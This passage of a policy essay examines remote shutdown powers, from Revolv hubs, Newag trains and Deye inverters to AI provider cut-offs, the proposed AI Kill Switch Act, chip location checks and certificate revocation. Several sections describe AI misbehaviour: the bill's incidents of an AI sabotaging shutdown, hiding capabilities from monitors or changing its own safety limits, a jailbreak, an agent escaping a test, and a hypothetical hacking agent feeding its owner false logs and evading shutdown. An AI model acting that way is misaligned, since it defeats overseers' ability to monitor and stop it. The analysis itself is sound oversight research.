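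Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google's parent company, disabled a product by shutting down the servers it relied on. In October 2014, Nest bought Revolv, whose $299 hub let users control lights, locks and thermostats from a phone app. The hub had its own radio transmitters but relied on a Revolv cloud service. Nest stopped selling the hub and in late February 2016 announced that it would no longer work after 15 May. In a letter to users quoted by The Next Web, Revolv said it was concentrating on a newer Nest platform and could no longer "allocate resources to Revolv".

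Nest told Fortune (2016) that it had given users 75 days' notice and would consider compensation case by case. The shutdown notice attracted little attention until a customer wrote an angry post about it on 4 April. Nest later offered full refunds. Perzanowski writes in *FTC's Revolv investigation* that Revolv had sold the hub with a "lifetime subscription", so buyers had good reason to expect the service to last.

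The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the shutdown. Its closing letter (FTC, 2016) dates the shutdown to 19 June, five weeks later than Nest had announced. FTC staff were concerned that customers would not expect the company to make the hubs unusable and could not reasonably avoid the harm. They still recommended no enforcement action, citing the refunds and the small number of hubs sold, but added that this did not mean Nest had obeyed the law. A larger company that refused refunds might therefore face a different result, but the case set no binding rule for other vendors.

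### Trains that stopped after a rival serviced them

In 2022, trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag stopped running in several parts of Poland. Some would not restart after independent workshops serviced them, and others stopped after traveling a million kilometers, according to Notes from Poland (2023). One workshop, SPS, could not find a fault. The operator that had hired it, Koleje Dolnośląskie, charged it about 2 million zloty (€462,000) in penalties and sent the trains back to Newag, which received an additional fee and then found them to be working.

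SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' control computers and decompiled it into human-readable code. They reported finding code that locked a train if it stood still for ten days or more, apparently on the assumption that it was in a workshop. But the condition also stopped trains that were only parked in sheds. The group later found code that locked trains located at particular independent workshops.

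In *Newag admits*, Woźniak describes a train that locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and worked again from the first day of the following month. The November date matched maintenance scheduled at an independent workshop in 2021. Poland's computer emergency response team considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. In *We've not been trained for this*, a talk by members of the group, q3k reports that operators had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took ten minutes.

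Newag denies all of this. Its white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Are Polish railways safe?"), argues that the company had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns harm its reputation. It also says SPS took on work for which it had no software license and then hired hackers to tamper with a safety system. The motive is more plausible than Newag suggests, because manufacturers and independent workshops compete for maintenance contracts, as Worth points out in *NEWAG's digital sabotage of Koleje Dolnośląskie (Dolny Śląsk) trains*. Even a small share of revenue can be worth protecting, especially if a rival's failure also sends the next contract back to the manufacturer.

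Newag had suggested that someone else might have tampered with the software. But when it sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement, demanding almost 6 million zloty, it stated that the defendants had installed no modified software. That makes it hard to blame Dragon Sector for the locks, though it doesn't prove who wrote them. Newag had a legal reason to say this, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, even by disabling a function. Dragon Sector had unlocked the trains by changing stored settings, not the program, so Newag argued that nobody had corrected an error and the exception did not apply. Woźniak replies that the researchers could not have known which setting to change without reading the program.

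The first hearing took place on 28 August 2024, and the judge rejected Newag's request to close the trial to the public. SPS was preparing a counterclaim over the stopped trains, according to Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. Newag says Poland's competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the complaint a civil matter. By the end of 2024, Dragon Sector counted six official investigations, two of them criminal.

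### Solar inverters in the wrong country

Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into household current. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye shut down and displayed a message that they were not permitted in the United States, the United Kingdom or Pakistan, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*. Deye also makes inverters for Sol-Ark, an American company that reportedly had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States, but other dealers had been importing Deye's own brand.

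Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed the message, and that it had not controlled any device remotely. The inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and the warning had appeared without human interaction. Deye said models without US safety certification could be dangerous. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected households a possible solution, which BornCity describes as a discount on equivalent inverters.

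Deye wrote the rule that stopped the inverters, even if nobody at the company sent a command. Its safety argument would be stronger if it had warned owners first, since the models already lacked certification when they were installed. Owners also reported shutdowns in Canada, Panama and Costa Rica, which conflicts with Deye's account, though these reports come from online forums and comments. One commenter on BornCity described 16 days without power or water in Costa Rica before Deye supplied an unlock code. If the concern was the public grid, Deye could perhaps have stopped the inverters from feeding power into it while letting them keep supplying the house.

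The US Federal Communications Commission has since added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, according to SunSpec, a solar industry group. To count as domestic, an inverter must generally be manufactured in the United States and, through 2028, have at least 65% domestic components by cost. The rule covers far more companies than Deye. It also doesn't protect buyers from an American vendor that disables its own products.

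### When a vendor should be able to disable a product

Theft is a good argument for remote locks. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The thieves could still sell the machines for parts, but the lock made them worth much less. The incident also proved that such harvesters can be disabled from a distance. A farmer who buys one has to trust that the company will never lock it by mistake or under pressure, and that no intruder will learn how to lock it.

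Owners, rather than vendors, could control remote disabling. Since 2015, California has required new smartphones to let their owners lock them after a theft. This limits an owner's mistake to one phone, whereas a vendor's mistake can affect every customer. A lender has a reason to keep the control itself if it wants to disable the cars of customers who fall behind on payments, but a former employee can then use it against customers who have paid, as happened at the Austin dealership.

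A vendor has a stronger case for disabling a product remotely when the product has a dangerous defect, because the vendor may be the only party that knows about the defect and can reach every unit. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note7 phones after batteries caught fire, and then sent an update that prevented unreturned phones in the United States from charging. The phone network Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, because some customers might have no other phone in an emergency. Samsung could reasonably give priority to the fire risk because it had already warned owners and offered them a refund or replacement. Deye's customers had received neither a warning nor such an offer before their inverters stopped.

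### AI providers that cut off their customers

An AI provider can cut off a customer by refusing its requests, so it doesn't need to build a lock into its product. The harm to the customer depends on the contract, how much notice the provider gives and how quickly the customer can switch to another provider.

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its Claude 3.x capacity from Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and cited limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf replied that it had been willing to pay. Free and trial users lost direct access to the models, and Windsurf offered its customers a discount on Google's Gemini.

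OpenAI announced a similar cut-off of Cursor, another coding tool, in 2026. The announcement came 15 days after SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August, according to Beam AI. Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* reports that OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would honor OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic.

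Providers also withdraw products from all users. According to OmbuLabs, OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in February 2026, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it. In August it closed the Assistants API, which many developers had used to build chatbots. Kilo reports that OpenAI provided no automated way to migrate, so developers had to export conversations by hand and rebuild them in a newer format. The table also lists the suspension of the Argentine company Belo, a decision Anthropic later reversed.

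| What the provider withdrew | Notice | Reason given | What customers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude 3.x capacity for Windsurf, June 2025 | under 5 days | reported sale to OpenAI; limited computing capacity | use Gemini, or their own Claude keys |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | very few users | use a different model |
| Belo's Claude accounts, April 2026 | none | suspected policy violation | use Gemini for some work until Claude returned 15 hours later |
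| Assistants API, August 2026 | a year | newer interface available | export conversations and rebuild |
| OpenAI models for Cursor, November 2026 | 75 days (proposed) | doubts about SpaceX's compliance | use the providers that already handled 95% of traffic |

Belo coped partly because it also happened to have Gemini, according to ModemGuides' *When AI Vendors Pull the Plug*. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo's only way to appeal was a web form.

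The harm from a cut-off depends on notice and on how much work goes to one provider. A product that sends a share *x* of its traffic to a provider, gets *N* days' notice and needs *S* days to switch loses *x*(*S* − *N*) days of traffic, or nothing if the notice is at least as long as the switch. If switching takes 30 days and the product gets five days' notice, it loses 15 full days of traffic with a 60% share at one provider, and little more than one day with a 5% share. Beam AI argues that Cursor's cut-off would have threatened the whole company if Cursor had relied on OpenAI for 60% of its traffic. With 75 days' notice, that would be true only if switching took much longer than a month or customers left because they preferred OpenAI's models.

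Windsurf and Cursor were losing access because of who owned them or was about to own them; the providers cited no rule violation. OmbuLabs reports that since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by entities based in countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. Providers are understandably reluctant to supply a competitor that might learn from their models or use scarce computing capacity, but they seldom need to cut off access within five days. They could stop taking new customers through the competitor's product and keep serving existing ones for two or three months.

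The US Department of Defense raised the same fear about one of its own suppliers in March 2026, when government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by turning off Claude or sending a harmful update if it disapproved of how the military was using the model. Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, answered that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and could not log in to military systems, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). In an appeal filing in April, Anthropic again said that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified networks, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

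If Anthropic's description is right, the military has the protection that Windsurf lacked. But Anthropic also cannot see what the deployed models are doing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If one of them behaved dangerously, Anthropic might not find out and could not stop it, so the military would have to detect the problem and stop the model itself.

### What protects the buyer

The cheapest safeguard is to tell buyers about the risk before the sale. Since 2025, California has required sellers who offer a digital book or film for people to "buy" to tell them that they are getting a license, unless the seller cannot take the item back. Such a notice would have answered Gawronski's complaint that nobody had warned him, but he would still have lost his copy. Disclosure also has to describe the right risk. Deye's *General Warranty Agreement* (2025) withholds warranty support from hybrid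 inverters sold and installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and Mexico. A buyer who reads that clause learns that Deye may not pay for repairs, but not that the inverter may switch itself off.

Advance notice is unsuitable for stolen goods because it gives the thief time to disconnect them. It suits closures and commercial disputes much better. The notice needs to be long enough for customers to find a replacement, and publicity during that period can help them, as it may have helped Revolv's owners get refunds.

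Letting a product run without the vendor's server gives the strongest protection against a closure. After Nest's announcement, a security strategist quoted by IFSEC Global (2016) called for open standards, which would let another company's software take over from an abandoned service. According to BornCity, Deye inverters that were not connected to the internet kept working. However, disconnecting a product also stops security fixes and any legitimate safety lock. Local operation is not enough if the software on board contains the lock and the owner is not allowed to inspect it, as the Newag trains show.

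A right to export data matters for AI services because a customer can replace a model more easily than years of conversations and settings. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to move their data to another provider, normally after no more than two months' notice and a 30-day transition. This helps customers who decide to leave, but if the provider suddenly locks an account, the customer needs the export to remain available afterwards or a recent copy stored elsewhere.

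Repair laws help owners remove a lock themselves. Since 2024, Colorado has required manufacturers of farm equipment to give owners and independent workshops the parts, software and tools they need for repairs. An EU directive that member states had to apply from July 2026 forbids manufacturers of products such as washing machines and phones from using software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason, but it does not cover trains or solar inverters. A train operator can partly close that gap by demanding the source code, or at least a license to modify the software, before signing the purchase contract. Newag makes a similar point against its own customer in its white paper, saying that Koleje Dolnośląskie bought eleven trains and never obtained the software or a license that its workshop could use.

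## Shutdown on a government's order

A government can halt an AI service by ordering the company that runs it to stop, even if the government controls none of the computers. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order that used export-control law to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days earlier. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented.

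The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that involved asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

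Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was a false halt, because this account of the evidence comes from Anthropic and a government has good reason not to publish a working jailbreak. It is clearer that the order, though it was about foreigners, also stopped every American customer from using the two models.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a shutdown power designed for AI in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies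 that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the thresholds could change without another vote in Congress.

Each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), promises a graduated framework that starts with slowing a system down. The bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating such a framework. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

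The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
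- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of loss of control include an AI system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorization, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. None of these has to cause harm, so a coding agent that edits its own permissions to finish a task might qualify. Officials could therefore act before anyone gets hurt, but they could also base an order on a minor malfunction. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

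Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to use this power and acts through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Some accounts of the bill attribute the power to the department and others to CISA. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, but neither can veto an order.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force during this process, so a company can wait up to a week for a decision while shut down. It can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Its customers have no right of appeal under the bill, even if the shutdown harms them more than it harms the company.

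The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the system may restart. Perez found the same gap in other AI governance instruments. The bill requires the Secretary to report to Congress the reasons for an order, but doesn't expressly require anyone to show the company the evidence.

Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. $20 million is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI system, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. A very large company could afford to resist for a while, although the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

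In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The British government refused a kill switch in September 2026.

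### The two incidents behind the bill

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the dispute over Fable, but it may cover neither. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. Testers provoke bad behavior deliberately, and without the exclusion, companies might test less because finding such behavior could lead to a shutdown. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agent got out. OpenAI could reply that it was still conducting "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

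The Fable jailbreak had caused no known harm, and a jailbroken model does what its user wants. To call that a loss of control, the Secretary would have to argue that the developer had not intended the user's goal. The bill also doesn't change export-control law, so the Commerce Department could issue another order like June's without following the new procedure.

### Is a mandated switch a backdoor?

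The policy analyst O'Grady (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that the bill would force companies to build a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls. Each chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field" along with the encrypted call, and officials who held that chip's key could use the field to decrypt the conversation. The government planned to split each key between two agencies.

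In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users evade its government backdoor. A forged access field had a one-in-65,536 chance of passing the chip's check, so a computer could keep guessing until one passed. Officials then could not decrypt the call. O'Grady writes that researchers found a flaw that year that let unauthorized parties exploit the backdoor, but Blaze's flaw let users escape it. The equivalent in an AI shutdown mechanism would be a system that keeps running after it is ordered to halt. Blaze's result is therefore better evidence that a mandated control may fail against someone who tries to evade it than that a thief will take it over.

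O'Grady acknowledges that the comparison is also limited because Clipper threatened the secrecy of communications, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. A stolen Clipper key could have exposed conversations without anyone noticing, and nobody could have made them private again. People notice a false halt quickly and can usually reverse it, though a hospital that relies on the system may not be able to wait.

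The bill adds little for an attacker to exploit when models run on a provider's own servers. Providers can already refuse requests, and the bill gives officials no password or key. But a company without a single command for stopping everything might have to build one, which an intruder or insider could then misuse. An attacker could also forge an order. The bill doesn't specify how a company should check that an order is genuine, and an employee worried about a $20 million daily penalty may rush the check.

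O'Grady's objection is much stronger for models on customers' hardware. The bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If that includes copies licensed to customers, developers would have to build in a remote shutdown control that may not exist today. Anthropic, for example, told a court that it had no way to switch off Claude on military systems. Adding such a control would give intruders a new way to disable the military's AI. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies distribute model weights when defining what it covers, but leaves open whether it covers licensed copies.

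The biggest change is legal, since a provider would now risk a penalty for refusing an order it thought was mistaken. Providers would also have to be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the service's own terms. An emergency order could require such suspensions only after a covered incident, but an official who wanted to silence particular users might find a minor loss of control to justify the order. The bill leaves the decision to one official, whereas Clipper would at least have required two agencies to cooperate.

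### The case for a legal duty

Supporters note that no US law requires developers to keep a working off switch. A voluntary one may fail when needed, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September. But the bill does not require drills, and the government must verify a shutdown only after ordering one. The bill's standards for shutting a system down are voluntary, and CISA would not have to publish them until 90 days after the deadline for the mandatory rules. A company could therefore comply with a switch that fails in an emergency, unless the Secretary's rules require tests.

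Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the press release that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", and expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers that their competitors can't. A bank might well prefer an agent that its supplier can stop, but that isn't a reason for the government to be able to order the stop. The same release cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result doesn't settle who should control it.

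The June order provides a better argument for government authority. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to stop the two models. Even Anthropic, which disagreed with that order, believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The bill would at least require a finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress.

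### Dependence on another country's law

O'Grady also asks what foreign government would want American AI agents if their makers had to keep a remote kill switch ready. The June order had already given foreign customers reason to worry because it excluded citizens of allied countries. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) predicted that the order would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

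Sanctions law can have a similar effect. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. That statement is consistent with Khan losing his account, and it would not reassure an organization whose officials might face sanctions.

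In July 2025, Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union placed Nayara under sanctions. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. An American supplier had interrupted an Indian company's work because of European sanctions, so a customer's service may depend on the laws of any country where its supplier does business.

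These cases suggest that the AI Kill Switch Act would increase a dependence that already exists. A foreign customer can reduce the risk by running a downloaded model, but the provider then can't shut that model down.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The dispute over backdoors extends to the chips that run AI. In 2025 NVIDIA said its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act, a bill to stop chip smuggling, forbids all three. O'Grady claims that it mandates a kill switch. The version introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), neither forbids all three nor mandates a kill switch.

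That version requires advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. It also orders a study of further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The study must consider whether each mechanism would introduce new vulnerabilities. Within two years of finishing the study, the Commerce Department would have to require any mechanisms it considered appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that these could include a remote off switch for smuggled chips.

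The Action Fund quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill should be construed as requiring a kill switch. The May 2025 Senate text has no such clause, so the quotation presumably comes from another version. The clause would only prevent officials from using this law to require a kill switch, and would not stop a manufacturer from installing one.

Later drafts offer several ways to comply. A draft substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies and "ping-based" location checks. In a ping-based check, a server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within half a millisecond proves that the chip is less than 50 miles away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a congested network can also cause delay.

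A location check reports where a chip is but can't stop the chip. It would become a shutdown mechanism if the chip's software stopped running after a failed check. The Action Fund notes that manufacturers could add location checks through a software update. That makes the checks easy to introduce, but another update might also be able to add a lock.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. NVIDIA's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November the bill was one of three chip-security measures that Congress was considering adding to its annual defense bill. Faisal (2026)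 reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that a Senate committee chairman approved adding three chip-export bills on 3 December. If the Chip Security Act is among them, its final wording will determine whether it allows a kill switch.

### Cutting the power

A shutdown order is of little use if the company refuses to obey or has lost control of its system. Officials might then try to cut off the electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. If companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court.

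Their example is an agent that a mid-sized company builds from a licensed model for commercial hacking work. It runs in a colocation center, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organizations while sending its owner false logs. The model's developer has no control over the agent or its hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help, because the company could easily earn less than $500 million from the agent.

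The table lists the six steps that Colgan and colleagues describe, from most precise to most disruptive. The last column applies the definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail | Could the Act compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | developer or deployer | the system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | no; it requires reports, not monitoring |
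| Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials | developer or cloud provider | the agent has accounts nobody knows about | yes, if the company is covered |
| Shut down the model | developer | copies run on other companies' machines | yes, if the developer is covered |
| Shut down the data center | its operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | only if the operator is a covered AI company |
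| Force network providers to disconnect it | many private companies | one missed connection may be enough | no |
| Cut grid power | utility, grid operator or government | backup power, or computers abroad | no |

Finding the right building may be difficult, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are more possible sites and they are less conspicuous. Backup generators are another obstacle, since data centers in two recent events kept running on their own power after losing their grid connection. If an agent can move to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to stop it.

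Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving the officials who would order a shutdown. A person could also deceive them, for example by forging evidence of a rogue agent to persuade them to cut power to a building full of unrelated businesses. Going to court takes time, but it lets a judge examine the evidence before those businesses lose power.

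## Compromise and error at the authorities that revoke trust

A website can lose its visitors even when its computers, network and power supply all work, because browsers warn people away from sites whose certificates they don't trust. A certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the name. An authority can also revoke the certificates it has issued, and so halt any site that uses them.

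When someone visits a bank's website, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks that the certificate names the right site, that it has not expired, and that its signature leads back to an authority on a list of trusted ones. Browser and operating system makers such as Mozilla, Microsoft, Google and Apple maintain these lists. By removing an authority, they can make browsers reject the certificates of every site that depends on it. Normally, any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website, so an intruder who wants to impersonate Google can break into whichever authority has the weakest security.

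### How a browser learns of a revocation

Authorities regularly publish signed revocation lists, which contain the serial numbers of revoked certificates. These lists can be long, and a browser with an old copy misses newer revocations. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead queries the authority's server about one certificate and receives a signed response.

An attacker can't forge that answer but may be able to block it. Suppose a thief has stolen a bank's private key and controls the wireless network in a café. The thief can send the café's customers to a fake bank and block their browsers' status queries. Like the services that consult the registry of AI agents, the browsers can be designed to fail open or fail closed. Browsers that fail open will accept the revoked certificate, while those that fail closed can't reach any site the authority serves whenever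 its status server is broken or flooded.

Browsers mostly fail open, accepting a certificate when they can't find out whether it has been revoked. A website can help by fetching a recent signed answer and sending it with its certificate, a method called stapling. But a thief would leave the answer out, so stapling stops the thief only if the browser knows to require it.

### False certificates from DigiNotar

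Revocation also depends on the authority knowing which certificates to revoke. An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and two weeks later reached the servers that issued certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report on the security company Fox-IT's investigation of the breach, found that the intruder had taken over all eight of these servers and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

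Issuing a certificate required a private key stored in a separate hardware module, which staff activated with smartcards. Some servers were automatically signing revocation lists, which also required an active key. Keeping the revocation service running had therefore given the intruder a chance to use those keys. (Later sections describe ways to protect an authority's most important keys.)

DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. It revoked the false certificates it found over the next eight days and believed it had contained the intrusion. It had missed a false certificate that covered google.com's subdomains, including Gmail.

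Attackers used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Google users, mainly in Iran. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) dates the active abuse to 4–29 August. The attackers probably corrupted the servers that translate website names into network addresses, so that people trying to reach Google reached an impostor. Many of their browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar, but DigiNotar had not revoked it, so it passed. Investigators later found that these checks came from 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, because people can share an address or use more than one.

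Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites and rejected the false one. On 28 August a Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

By then DigiNotar could not tell what else the intruder had issued. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, but the intruder had deleted or altered database records, and the logs were on the same servers. On 1 September DigiNotar switched its status server to a list of known valid certificates, which effectively revoked every certificate missing from its records. This might still have missed some forgeries, because the intruder may have been able to give a false certificate the same serial number as a genuine one. The remaining option was to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether.

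### The cost of distrusting DigiNotar

The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for its websites and for automated messages between computers. Lawyers, notaries, bailiffs, energy companies and the tax authority also used them, according to the interior minister's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2013). The magazine CIO reported that DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands. DigiNotar at first assured officials that the certificates it issued under the government's scheme were safe. On 2 September, Fox-IT said it could not rule out that the intruder had compromised those too, and that night the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations.

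Microsoft had already removed two root certificates at the top of DigiNotar's chains of trust from its list of trusted certificates on 29 August, and it now planned an automatic Windows update that would block every DigiNotar certificate. *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), records that officials feared disruption to payments, courts, local government, benefits and the police. The public would lose trust if officials called the certificates safe and Microsoft then revoked them, but calling them unsafe might itself cause the disruption.

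The government asked Microsoft for more time. Microsoft released the update worldwide but made it optional in the Netherlands for a week, until 13 September. According to the minister, Microsoft set no conditions. It did object to a joint press release because it did not want to appear to let a government direct its security decisions.

The delay was probably reasonable. According to Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, all the false certificates known to Microsoft depended on the two root certificates it had already removed. Users of Windows Vista and later were therefore protected against those certificates without the new update, though Microsoft was still working on protection for Windows XP.

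According to the Dutch magazine Computable, the government needed months to replace all the certificates. There was no government-wide register of the organizations that used them. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 to replace, and the government sent seven teams of specialists to help municipalities. The vehicle registry had to switch at the same moment as the police, insurers and everyone else connected to it, or their computers would have stopped accepting each other's messages. The Netherlands avoided a general breakdown. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

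The government already had six other certificate suppliers, but DigiNotar was still hard to replace. An organization can switch quickly only if it knows where it uses its certificates and its partners are ready to accept new ones. Banks and email providers that relied on one registry's signature to identify AI agents would face the same problem. If someone stole the registry's key, these companies would need another way to recognize genuine agents before they could safely reject the old signature.

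### Expired Firefox add-ons and frozen Mac applications

An expiry date is a halt order set in advance that takes effect even if everyone has forgotten it. Mozilla requires add-ons for its Firefox browser to carry its signature, which helps keep out malicious ones. On 3 May 2019, a certificate behind the signatures on all deployed add-ons expired, and almost all of them stopped working for millions of users. Mozilla had already generated a replacement but had not yet deployed it, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019).

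Staff had believed that Firefox ignored the expiry date. After an earlier incident, Mozilla had turned off expiry checks for the certificates on individual add-ons, which caused confusion about whether Firefox still checked the intermediate certificate used to sign them. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the test plan did not cover Firefox's behavior on future dates. Setting a test computer's clock forward a few weeks could have revealed the problem. Mozilla sent the fix through Studies, a system it normally used for experiments, so its ability to change users' browsers remotely also helped it recover.

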